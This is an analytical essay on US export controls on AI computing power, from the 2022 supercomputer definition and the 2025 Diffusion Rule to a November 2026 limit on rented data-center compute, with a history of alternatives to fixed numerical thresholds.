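A limit on single chips does not stop a buyer from collecting thousands of permitted ones or renting chips in another country. American officials have also tried to limit total computing power, first with a definition of a supercomputer in 2022 and then with country quotas in January 2025. In November 2026 they turned to the computing power that data centers rent to Chinese companies.

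### A hundred petaflops in 41,600 cubic feet

The October 2022 rule that set the first AI chip limits also restricted supercomputers. It defined a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical speed of at least 100 petaflops (100,000 teraflops) at 64-bit precision, or 200 petaflops at 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet or less. An exporter who knew an item was for such a machine in China needed a license, even for many chips and computers far below the limits for individual products. Two of China's best-known supercomputers, Tianhe-2A and Sunway TaihuLight, had peak speeds of about 101 and 125 petaflops, so officials may have chosen the 100-petaflop limit with them in mind.

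Exporters can use the volume to tell where one machine ends. Without it, all of a cloud company's computers might count as one system because a network connects them.

But the volume also turns the rule into a limit on density. The space holds 400 racks of the rule's example size, 4 feet by 4 feet and 6.5 feet high. A machine that fills the space and exactly meets the limit averages a quarter of a petaflops per rack, equivalent to about 13 A100s. A later Nvidia rack with 72 GB200-generation chips delivers about 2.9 petaflops at 64-bit precision. Thirty-five of those racks reach the limit in less than a tenth of the space, so the definition covers smaller installations as machines get denser.

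An operator with enough floor space can avoid the definition by spreading the machine out. At three H100s per rack, any 400 racks have only about 80 petaflops, no matter how many more the machine includes. Ten thousand H100s at that spacing would take up about 53,000 square feet, slightly less than an American football field. The extra cables and floor space would cost money and slow the machine somewhat, but the building would cost much less than the chips. An exporter might even read the definition as covering only systems that fit entirely inside the specified space, in which case adding racks could take a machine out of the controls, though officials presumably did not intend that.

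The choice of precision caused more trouble for AI. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which together perform about 137 petaflops at 32 bits but only about 2 at 64 bits, because Nvidia had cut the chip's 64-bit capability. By those figures, the machine, one of the best known for AI training in China, did not count as a supercomputer. Nvidia's chips also have a faster mode that rounds 32-bit numbers to 19 bits. If that counts as 32-bit arithmetic, DeepSeek's machine reached about 1,000 petaflops, five times the limit. The rating depends on a convention, as the processing data rate did in the 1980s.

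CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* argues that the 2022 rule underestimated how far developers could get by using large numbers of weaker chips, a method it calls radically inefficient but effective. The supercomputer definition was the part of the rule best suited to stopping that method, but it applied only to machines in China, so a Chinese company could use machines elsewhere.

### Computing power without an export

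In January 2009, BIS advised that supplying computing capacity over a network was not subject to the export regulations, and repeated this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The chip stays where it is, and the customer receives the results of the calculation. BIS took a similar view of software that a foreign customer used on an American server but could not download.

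This position was harmless when renting a computer was a slow substitute for owning one. By the 2020s, large AI developers routinely trained their models on rented machines. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes how iFlyTek, a Chinese speech-recognition company that could not buy A100s itself, rented access to them through third parties.

The 2023 chip rule covered sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips from a Malaysian or Singaporean owner. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for buyers the chip controls restrict.

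Members of Congress doubted that BIS had clear authority to stop it. On January 12, 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled items over the internet or through cloud services (Latham & Watkins, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*). The bill was still pending in early December.

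### Quotas for countries and buyers

The Biden administration had tried a much broader approach a week before it left office. The AI Diffusion Rule, issued on January 13, 2025, required a license to export advanced chips to any country. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) reasons that training the most advanced models requires large clusters of chips, so controlling where clusters are built would control who could train the models. It also cites reports that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy chips in uncontrolled countries.

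The rule divided countries into three groups. Close allies and partners, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could get chips under an exception with no quota. Applications for China and other countries under US arms embargoes faced a presumption of refusal. Every other country had a quota on the combined total processing performance (TPP) of the chips it could get. TPP is the measure BIS uses for single chips.

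Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* gives the main figures. The last two columns show those figures divided by the TPP of an H100 (15,824) and of a B300 (about 56,000).

| What the figure limited | Total TPP | In H100s | In B300s |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shipment to a small buyer without advance notice to BIS | 3.2 million | 202 | 57 |
| One small buyer's purchases in a year without a license | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 480 |
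| Chips for one buyer in an allied country before BIS had to see its certificate | 253 million | 16,000 | 4,500 |
| All licensed chips for one country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 49,900 | 14,100 |

Officials evidently started with round numbers of H100s and converted them into total computing power. A country could double its quota by giving the United States security assurances. The basic quota was small. In 2024 the AI company xAI installed about 100,000 H100s at one site in Memphis, twice what a country could receive in three years without those assurances.

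The limit for small buyers would have been harder to enforce than the country quota. Purchases under the small-buyer exception did not count toward the country's quota, so ten shell companies could have received 17,000 H100s a year between them. Buyers had to certify that they were within the limit, but a shell company set up to deceive would have signed the certification anyway.

The rule also set percentage limits for large data-center operators that BIS had approved in advance. An approved company from an allied country could put at most 25 percent of its AI computing power outside the allied group, and at most 7 percent in any single country there. An American company had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States. The permitted amount would grow with the company, so there was no fixed amount to go out of date. The percentages also favored the largest companies,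 since 7 percent of a huge total could be far more than another operator's fixed quota.

Companies were to start complying on May 15, 2025, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, amid protests from industry and partner governments, according to Morrison Foerster. Nobody therefore knows whether BIS could have kept count of all the chips in more than a hundred countries. Chips for Chinese companies abroad still required a license because that requirement predated the rule, as BIS (2026) reminded exporters in guidance dated May 31.

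### Twelve million TPP

On November 19, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally withdrew most of the Diffusion Rule, including its control on the trained weights of AI models. The same document introduced a limit on rented computing power, which BIS announced had been written by the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen another BIS rule that BIS did not write.

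A supplier now needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center if it knows the center will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters in Macau, China or another country under a US arms embargo. Subsidiaries count if their ultimate parent company is in one of those countries. BIS will judge applications case by case.

The limit still applies to the chips. BIS did not declare that renting out a computer is an export, and Wiley considers the agency's old position narrowed rather than abandoned. Anyone who exports a chip, re-exports it or changes its use within a foreign country needs a license. A chip installed in Virginia has never left the United States, so the new limit apparently does not stop a Chinese company from renting it. The Remote Access Security Act would address that case more directly.

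The legal basis is also less direct for chips that were already abroad. According to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), data centers already serving Chinese customers above the limit must get a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions." Losing future supplies may be worse than a fine for an operator that needs new chips every year or two.

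BIS added a separate license requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it considers more likely than other countries to let chips through to forbidden buyers. American companies are exempt there if they file monthly reports. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and the Singapore company Megaspeed for chips, some of which may have gone to China. BIS also threatened import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion.

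### What counts as one data center

Twelve million TPP is equivalent to 758 H100s:

12,000,000 / 15,824 ≈ 758.3

That is easy to check in a single building with a single Chinese customer. It is harder with most cloud companies, which move jobs between sites and may sell to resellers with customers of their own.

BIS therefore adds up the computing power of "linked data centers," which Morrison Foerster describe as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. This fixes the flaw that Lawrence found in 1989, when officials rated sixteen connected processors as one because each had its own memory. But almost every large cloud company connects its sites to some extent. It is unclear whether sites in Singapore and Tokyo are a unified whole if a company copies customers' files between them for safety but never splits a calculation between them.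 Morrison Foerster suggest that operators consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest. An operator could do that to comply, or could separate several groups of 700 chips only on paper so that BIS doesn't count them together.

The limit does not stop a Chinese company from renting 700 H100s from each of several unconnected owners. Training one model across their sites would be slow, because the chips would have to exchange results over long distances. Answering users' questions is much easier to divide, since each site can run its own copy of a finished model.

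Whether an operator exceeds the limit also depends on whose use counts. In explaining the rule, BIS refers in one place to computing power for "companies" and in another to computing power for "an entity." If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s in one building, they exceed the limit together but not separately, so a cautious operator will add up their use.

TPP is a rate, so a limit on it does not restrict how long a customer can use the chips. A Chinese customer who rents 1,000 H100s for a day exceeds the limit but uses only 24,000 chip-hours, while one who rents 700 for a year stays below the limit and uses 6.1 million, more than twice what DeepSeek needed for the final training of V3. A limit in chip-hours would better reflect how much training a customer can do, but operators would have to report usage continuously, and a customer could avoid the limit by splitting its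 work across several accounts.

The exemption for commercial recommender systems, which choose products or videos to show a user, depends on what the computing is used for. BIS considers these systems less threatening. But the same chips can also train a language model, and the operator may not be able to see which a customer is doing. Morrison Foerster also sees room for argument over how the exemption fits with the 90-day deadline.

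Their strongest objection is to BIS's account of earlier arrangements in which Chinese companies used chips in foreign data centers. They consider several of its assertions significant but contestable. An operator could reasonably have relied on the opinions of 2009 and 2014. But those opinions concerned the service, so they do not necessarily mean that a supplier could deliver chips to a data center built for a Chinese company. The distinction could matter a good deal for companies that BIS investigates.

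Finally, a data center that buys chips to serve a local bank and later rents them to a Chinese company needs a license for the change, even if it bought the chips secondhand. Putting the chips into a foreign-made server does not remove this requirement, because the usual allowance for small amounts of American content does not apply.

### The same number in fewer chips

Like most of the ceilings since the 1970s, the 12 million figure is fixed while the hardware improves.

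| Chip | TPP | Number that stays within 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| A chip exactly at the license limit | 4,800 | 2,500 |
| A100 (2020) | 4,992 | 2,403 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,824 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | 574 |
| B300 (2025) | About 56,000 | 214 |
| A leading chip of 2030, at the same pace | About 630,000 | 19 |

The last row assumes that TPP will rise about elevenfold from 2025 to 2030, as it did between the A100 and the B300. Three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks already exceed the limit, and by 2030 a third of one rack might. A Chinese company renting that much could be a bank or a game studio with no interest in developing advanced models. BIS would then have to choose, as it did with computers in the 1990s, between raising the limit and processing license applications for ordinary customers.

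Better products affect a limit on total computing power differently from a limit on one product, however. In 1999 a better desktop computer could exceed the limit by itself and bring millions of customers under control. Under a limit on total computing power, buyers can get fewer of the better chips without a license, but the computing power available to them stays roughly constant. For some work, it may even fall. About half of the B300's gain in TPP over the H100 comes from 4-bit arithmetic, which is useful mainly for running finished models. For training at 16 bits, 214 B300s have about a third less computing power than 758 H100s.

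As training methods improve, though, the same computing power can train a better model. At the speed of DeepSeek's H800s, 758 H100s would finish V3's final training run in about 3,700 hours, or five months. A Chinese company can therefore rent enough computing power at a single site, without a license, to repeat that run. By late 2026 V3 was well behind the leading models, and a company that needs five months for each attempt cannot experiment much. The limit looks tight enough to hinder a leading developer today. Whether it still will in 2030 depends on whether training methods improve faster than the leading developers increase their spending, since a fixed amount of computing power is less useful when competitors have far more.

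The rental limit contrasts oddly with the policy on selling chips. BIS approved 150,000 chips for Tencent to own in China, about 200 times the rental limit if they are all H200s. Both purchases and large rentals need a license, and BIS can approve either. But if 800 rented H100s in Malaysia are dangerous enough to need a license, it is hard to see what total would have been too many for Tencent. The rental limit makes more sense as a way for officials to find out who is using the chips than as an estimate of how many are dangerous.

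### Reactions in Washington, Beijing and the industry

John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House committee on China, welcomed the rule as a sign that the United States was serious about closing loopholes. He said in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the best American AI chips were "simply not for sale" to China. Supporters of tighter controls still wanted the Remote Access Security Act, partly because a later administration could withdraw a regulation as easily as this one had withdrawn the Diffusion Rule.

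BIS issued the document as an interim final rule, which took effect at once, so companies had little chance to object beforehand. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster recommends that companies consider commenting on the 12 million figure and the method of adding up data centers.

Customers reacted faster. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or canceled in the roughly two weeks since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Some of the delayed business may resume once operators have licenses. The firm expects Chinese developers to train more of their models at home and run them abroad. The rule is weakest against running models abroad, because running a model is the work that splits most easily among small, unconnected sites.

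In SemiAnalysis's *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing a combined total of more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. At about 1.4 kilowatts for each H100 and its share of the server, that would be roughly a million chips, more than BIS had approved for sale to China by May. Even if the estimate is only half right, a limit on renting leaves out a very large source of computing power. Such a limit might also increase smuggling, since a company that can no longer rent chips in Malaysia has more reason to smuggle them into China.

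China's commerce ministry warned on November 17 of countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). A month earlier the ministry had proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. It is unclear whether the draft defines any of them by a number. Its approach to remote access is nearly the opposite of the American rule's. AsiaOne reported in October that the draft would cover deploying a restricted Chinese model overseas but would let foreign customers use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface.

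## Alternatives to a fixed number, from the 1976 Bucy report to the present

The rental limit of November 2026 is another fixed number. Fifty years earlier, a Pentagon panel advised the US government to focus less on products and more on the knowledge of how to make them. Officials and outside experts have since proposed many ways to replace fixed ceilings or keep them up to date.

### Controlling know-how instead of products

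The Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976) is usually called the Bucy report, after the panel's chairman, J. Fred Bucy, an executive at the chip maker Texas Instruments. It covers airframes, jet engines, instruments and semiconductors, and concludes that in all four fields an adversary gains much more from learning to design and manufacture a product than from owning one. A government also cannot take knowledge back after releasing it.

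The panel ranked 17 ways of transferring technology. Turnkey factories, which a supplier builds and hands over ready to run, came first and trade exhibits last. Sales of finished products were near the bottom, because engineers who take a product apart rarely discover how it was made.

Bucy's panel therefore wanted strict controls on detailed manufacturing instructions, on products sold with extensive technical training, and on "keystone" equipment, the one special machine that completes an otherwise ordinary production line. In return, it wanted the government to release most products quickly and drastically shorten CoCom's list. Most of the panel's industry members worked for companies that sold such products, so the advice suited them, but it would also restrict the factory deals that some of their competitors were making.

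Congress adopted the idea in the Export Administration Act of 1979, which told the Defense Department to draw up a Militarily Critical Technologies List. The list was supposed to make controls more selective, but by the late 1980s it had grown so broad that *NAS Panel Calls for Reform of US Export Controls* described it as covering "virtually every high technology known." Nearly any advanced manufacturing process has some military use, and officials have more to fear from leaving one out than from including it.

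The advice on keystone equipment has worked better. Controls on chip-making machines probably did more to hold back Soviet computing than the ceilings on computers did, and they are a large part of why Huawei has difficulty making AI chips today. But officials still needed numbers to define the equipment and the factories. For example, the October 2022 rules restrict supplies to Chinese factories that make logic chips of the 16- or 14-nanometer generation or better. These numbers are easier to enforce than a limit on chips because only a few companies make the most advanced machines, and customers depend on those companies for service.

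### Releasing what buyers can get elsewhere

The 1979 law also gave exporters a way to get a product released from control. If foreign suppliers sold enough of a comparable product to make the control ineffective, the Commerce Department was supposed to drop the license requirement, unless the president decided that national security required keeping it. CoCom's list reviews involved a similar test. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* describes American technical groups that compared what the United States, its allies, neutral countries and communist countries could each make, and asked how easily a buyer could substitute something else.

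The difficulty was deciding which products were comparable. The Heritage Foundation's *A Need for Tighter Controls on High Tech Exports* accepted that a control serves no purpose if buyers can get a truly comparable product and governments cannot cut off the supply, but it called for standards for judging comparability. In 1987 a National Academies panel proposed bringing other technologically advanced countries into a common system of controls, so that fewer comparable products would be available from outside it.

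The Commerce Department has applied the test to equipment for etching chips. In 2014 an American trade group petitioned the department to release one type of etching machine because a Chinese company, AMEC, was making comparable ones. The department agreed in early 2015, and the license requirement for that type ended. In December 2024 BIS put new controls on certain other etching equipment used to make advanced chips. The 2015 decision was reasonable, but it gave little indication of which etching machines would matter nine years later.

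A mass-market test depends on how a product is sold instead of who makes it. A bill that the Senate passed in September 2001 would have lifted controls on products that companies sold in large volumes through normal commercial channels and that customers could use without specialized help from the manufacturer. The House never passed it, but encryption rules already used a similar test. The test suits products that are impossible to track, but a product that sells in large numbers can still be harmful. For example, exporters asked to send China 3.4 million AI chips in 2026, enough to count as a mass market by most standards.

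### The Cray supercomputer sold to India

A government can also approve a machine above the ceiling and supervise its use. The Defense Science Board panel criticized this approach in 1976. For small and medium computers, supervision amounted to an occasional visit by the seller's representative, who had a commercial reason not to find violations. For large ones, the seller kept staff on site, but even they could not be sure of detecting misuse. Operating a large Western computer also taught Soviet programmers skills they could later use in military work.

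The method had a more serious trial in India, which wanted a supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*, the machine could produce a ten-day forecast in five hours, compared with more than 150 hours on less powerful computers. But India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974, and the Soviet Union was its main arms supplier. After a year of deadlock, negotiators reached a tentative agreement on safeguards in December 1986. The United States had reportedly dropped its demands that Americans operate the computer and make surprise inspections, which India considered violations of its sovereignty.

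The two governments still had to agree on a model. India asked for Cray's XMP-24, which had two processors, but in October 1987 it settled for the single-processor XMP-14, priced at $20 million, according to *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer* in the Los Angeles Times. The next month, the record of India's upper house, the Rajya Sabha (1987), shows a minister telling parliament that the two models used identical processors and that the governments would consult regularly so that later American exports kept pace with technology. India's weather forecasting center, NCMRWF, put the machine into service in March 1989.

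The computer remained under direct American security until 1994, according to *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996). There is some evidence that the supervision worked. In May 1992 the Times of India complained that scientists had been unable to use the computer for "urgent calculations" on a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles. Stuart Auerbach mentions the complaint in a 1993 Washington Post article, reprinted in *Delayed delivery obsoleted a Cray XMP-EA SN1205 before delivery* (2021). Cray cited the complaint as proof that the safeguards were effective. The refusals don't rule out hidden misuse, but they show that the conditions kept at least some weapons designers off the machine.

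A second sale fell through. Cray built a $10 million machine for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, and American agencies then argued for two years about how to supervise it. India withdrew in December 1992. By then the design was 11 years old and Cray could not find another buyer, so it used the machine to test spare parts.

India had meanwhile spent $10 million developing its own supercomputer, the Param, which linked up to 256 small, readily available computers. India could use it for nuclear work without seeking anyone's permission. Auerbach reports that the latest version was 28 times as powerful as the Cray India had ordered, though that figure probably overstates the Param's advantage on problems that are hard to divide among processors. A Param cost about $350,000, and its 14 buyers included two research institutes in Russia.

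Cray's director of international trade, Lisa Kjaer, said the US government had "essentially created competition" for American companies. Gary Milhollin, whose research group opposed the sale, thought that making India build its own machine vindicated the policy. India began the Param program in 1988, before the second sale collapsed, so the quarrel over the first Cray more likely prompted it. The delay may have deprived India of a few years of convenient computing, but it also kept the United States from watching what the institute did with the machine. In 1996 another American company, Digital Equipment, shipped the same institute a supercomputer, according to The Washington Post's *Made in America* (1998).

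In 1991 the United States and Japan made close supervision a standard condition for selling supercomputers to countries of concern. The Los Angeles Times' *Supercomputer Export Curbs Planned* lists inspection of customers' programs among the measures. Such supervision was practical for a few dozen machines but not for thousands. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that in January 2002 a Commerce Department official told Congress of a backlog of about 700 inspections of exported computers, although some of those machines were no longer advanced enough to be worth checking. The regulations still contained a requirement for security safeguard plans in August 2026, according to the online copy on CustomsMobile.

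### Twelve ideas from 2000

In December 2000, GAO concluded that clusters had made the controls on single computers ineffective. It collected 12 possible remedies from officials, laboratories and computer companies but did not test whether any would work.

| Idea | How it would work | Main objection or difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Count processors | Require a license for a computer with, say, eight or more | Experts disagree about what counts as one processor |
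| Measure power use | Compare watts per MTOPS with the size of the box | Equally fast computers get different scores in different boxes |
| Use a benchmark | Time the computer on a standard test, such as Linpack | Results change with the operating system, and designers can design around the test |
| Follow sales | Set the limit at a multiple of the speed of a mass-produced processor | Sales data may be unreliable and have no connection to national security |
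| Follow the Top 500 | License only computers fast enough for a chosen rank on the list of the world's fastest | None recorded |
| Tag and monitor | Attach a device that reports to the United States | Customers can tamper with it, and it cannot tell what a calculation is for |
| Rate full capacity | Count a computer's empty processor slots as if they were full | Buyers can still link computers or install newer chips |
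| Match clusters | Raise the limit to what linked computers can do | Officials could not apply the method consistently |
| Control software | Make military programs run only on authorized machines | Officials cannot control commercial programs |
| Control connections | License the switches and cards that link computers | Manufacturers around the world make them |
| Measure memory bandwidth | Control machines that move data quickly between processor and memory | Still under review |
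| Prepare countermeasures | Plan military responses to the spread of fast computers | Required studies ignored computers that needed no license |

Sandia National Laboratories worked out the sales idea in the most detail. Every six months the Commerce Department would identify the American processors that had entered mass production, and the limit would rise with them. Before exporting a new computer to a restricted country, its maker would have to sell perhaps 100 or 500 of them at home, to show that it was an ordinary commercial product. Actual sales would have replaced the industry's sales forecasts, which proved badly wrong in 2002.

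Supporters of the Top 500 idea liked that the list used a public test and would not jump because of one or two new chips. But its compilers depend on computer owners and experts to answer a questionnaire, so a country could influence the limit by not reporting its machines. Chinese centers have largely stopped reporting their newest ones in recent years.

GAO recommended that a panel of experts compare all the options. The Commerce and Defense Departments replied that they were already studying the matter, but gave GAO no evidence of a study that covered more than a replacement for MTOPS. In 2001, the Center for Strategic and International Studies argued that no single measure could adequately describe a computer system's performance. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, defenders of MTOPS thought an imperfect measure was better than none.

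Policymakers later returned to several of these ideas. Officials raised the limit to match the performance of clusters in January 2001, and later used connection speed and memory bandwidth to restrict AI chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would revive tagging by requiring exported AI chips to verify their location. That could expose smuggling but would not reveal what the chips were calculating.

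### Staying a set number of generations ahead

For years American officials tried to keep China about two generations behind in chip manufacturing. If each generation doubles performance, this rule allows

permitted performance = best current performance / 2^k

where k is the number of generations. At two generations, the buyer can have a quarter of the best performance, and the permitted level rises whenever the best does. With a new generation every two years, the buyer stays four years behind.

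This "sliding scale" keeps the ceiling from becoming outdated, but it works only if officials can measure the gap and control what closes it. GAO reported in April 2002 that China had cut its lag in chip manufacturing from between seven and ten years in 1986 to two years or less. The policy was supposed to maintain a lag of three or four years. American companies had received licenses for much of the equipment, and other countries had looser rules.

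Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in a speech on September 16, 2022, that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough in foundational technologies such as advanced chips, where the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible." Three weeks later the government issued its first AI chip limits.

A fixed number suits Sullivan's aim because it becomes stricter as American chips improve. The H100, Nvidia's best chip of 2022, had 3.3 times the processing performance that triggered the license requirement, and the B300 of 2025 had almost 12 times that threshold. In the 1990s officials had treated a growing gap between the limit and the newest computers as a reason to raise the limit, but now they wanted the gap. The approach works only if China cannot make good chips in large numbers itself.

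The second Trump administration partly returned to the older thinking. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended sales of the H20 in July 2025 by calling it Nvidia's fourth-best chip. The H200, which officials made eligible for licenses in January 2026, was one generation behind.

### A moving line for model weights

The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 set country quotas and also contained the first American export control on AI models themselves. It required a license to export the weights of a closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private) if training took at least 10^26 operations. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40 percent of its peak speed would reach that total in about a month.

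BIS controlled model weights because a thief can copy them and send them anywhere instantly. Customers abroad could still use the models through apps and programming interfaces. BIS also argued that slowing the spread of weights would give developers time to understand the risks of each generation of models and build protections before its weights left the country.

The rule required no license for open-weight models, which anyone can download, or for closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, even if their training had passed 10^26 operations. As open-weight models improved, older closed models would therefore become exempt without any action by officials. This was a foreign-availability test built into the limit, except that it did not matter which country the open-weight model came from.

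Its weak point was the comparison. If officials judged power by training operations, an efficient open model would count for too little. DeepSeek's V3 has 37 billion active weights and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, its training took

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations,

a thirtieth of the limit, although V3 performed about as well as the leading American models of its time. Judging models by test scores would have avoided this mistake, but developers can train for a test, and a model may be ahead on one and behind on another.

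Nobody found out how the exemption would work in practice, because the Trump administration never enforced the rule.

### Chip limits with a schedule or an index

In August 2025 Representative Moolenaar of the House committee on China proposed a "rolling technical threshold" for AI chips. The United States would sell China only chips slightly better than the best that Chinese companies could make in volume, so Chinese customers would have a reason to keep buying American chips but would gain little from them. He also wanted to limit China's total AI computing power to a tenth of America's.

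Officials could still disagree about what counts as a slight advantage and what counts as volume production. Huawei's 910C has a total processing performance of about 12,500. The H200's is about 27 percent higher, which might be called slight on a generous reading. But the US government estimated that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips in 2025. If that is too few to count as volume production, the limit should be much lower. China could also influence the limit by hiding or exaggerating its production.

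In December 2025, Senators Pete Ricketts and Chris Coons proposed nearly the opposite, a 30-month freeze on the limits. Their bill, the SAFE Chips Act, would have required the Commerce Department to refuse licenses during that time for any chips better than those China could already buy. After the freeze, the department would have had to brief Congress a month before changing the rules. The sponsors evidently feared that officials would raise the limits too readily.

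Specialists at a Defense Department meeting in 1997 advised reconsidering any measure of computer performance every two years, a period in which performance grows 2.5-fold if it doubles every 18 months. When the Clinton administration reviewed its computer limits in 1999, it wanted a policy that would remain effective for at least six months, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security.

Japan has tried automatic increases in a different field, government purchases of supercomputers. Under an arrangement with the United States, the speed at which special purchasing procedures apply rose by a factor of 1.2 a year, to 2.4 petaflops in December 2020 and 2.88 a year later, according to the Trade Compliance Center, a US government office. The scheduled increases then ended, and the threshold was to stay at 2.88 petaflops until the two governments had reviewed it and agreed on a new one.

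### Precise rules or case-by-case judgment

Under all these proposals, officials still have to choose how much to settle in advance by rule and how much to decide on each application. A precise rule is easy to apply, and a company can check whether a product would be restricted before designing it. But the company can then design the product to fit the rule, as Nvidia did with the A800, H800 and H20. Officials who judge each sale can respond to such a product as soon as they see it, but the exporter has to wait for a decision and cannot be sure of the outcome.

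Delay is the best-documented drawback of relying on judgment. In the mid-1970s the Commerce Department received more than 200 license applications a day. The Defense Science Board reported that the department decided only about 35 percent of applications for communist countries within three weeks, and proposed answering 90 percent of all applications within ten days. In fiscal year 2023, BIS took an average of 38 days and refused about 2 percent of nearly 38,000 applications. Reuters reported in August 2025 that thousands of applications had stalled and that the backlog was the longest in more than 30 years.

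Buyers respond to delay and uncertainty by looking elsewhere. A National Academies committee reported in 1987 that foreign customers were avoiding the cost of American controls and had come to see the United States as an unreliable supplier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*. India's Param supercomputer is an example. A quick refusal would at least have saved Cray from building a machine it couldn't sell.

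The best evidence for relying on judgment rather than a fixed number comes from the Russian computer sales of 1996. Officials refused licenses to the two companies that applied to supply the nuclear weapons ministry. Silicon Graphics never applied, because the rule left sellers to judge whether a customer was civilian and it decided that its customer was. The Christian Science Monitor's *Of Supercomputers And National Security* quotes a description of that decision as "very subjective."

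A performance ceiling cannot allow a faster computer while blocking a slower one, yet officials may consider the slower one more dangerous. When Israeli universities wanted to buy a Cray and several smaller computers in the 1990s, the Energy Department first opposed the Cray, then voted to allow it but not the smaller machines. It reasoned that scientists secretly working on a bomb would be less likely to get caught using their own small computer than a large shared one, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers*. An official who disagreed thought no safeguards could work on the Cray because so many people would have access to it.

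Votes can also change under pressure. In October 1995 experts from five US agencies voted against selling a 2,625-MTOPS Cray to Israel's defense ministry because the machine was going to a secret site. The Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site* reports that officials later approved the sale, and that the Pentagon had given Israel money for the computer. There may have been good reasons, since Israel was an ally, but outsiders could not check them.

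Companies lobby over numerical limits too. The computer industry got the limits it asked for in 1993, and its forecasts helped raise them in 2002. But a limit appears in a public rule, so auditors and competitors can examine it, as GAO did repeatedly. License decisions rarely get that scrutiny. The public learned which Chinese companies had permission to buy AI chips only when a congressional committee published the list, six months after the last approval on it.
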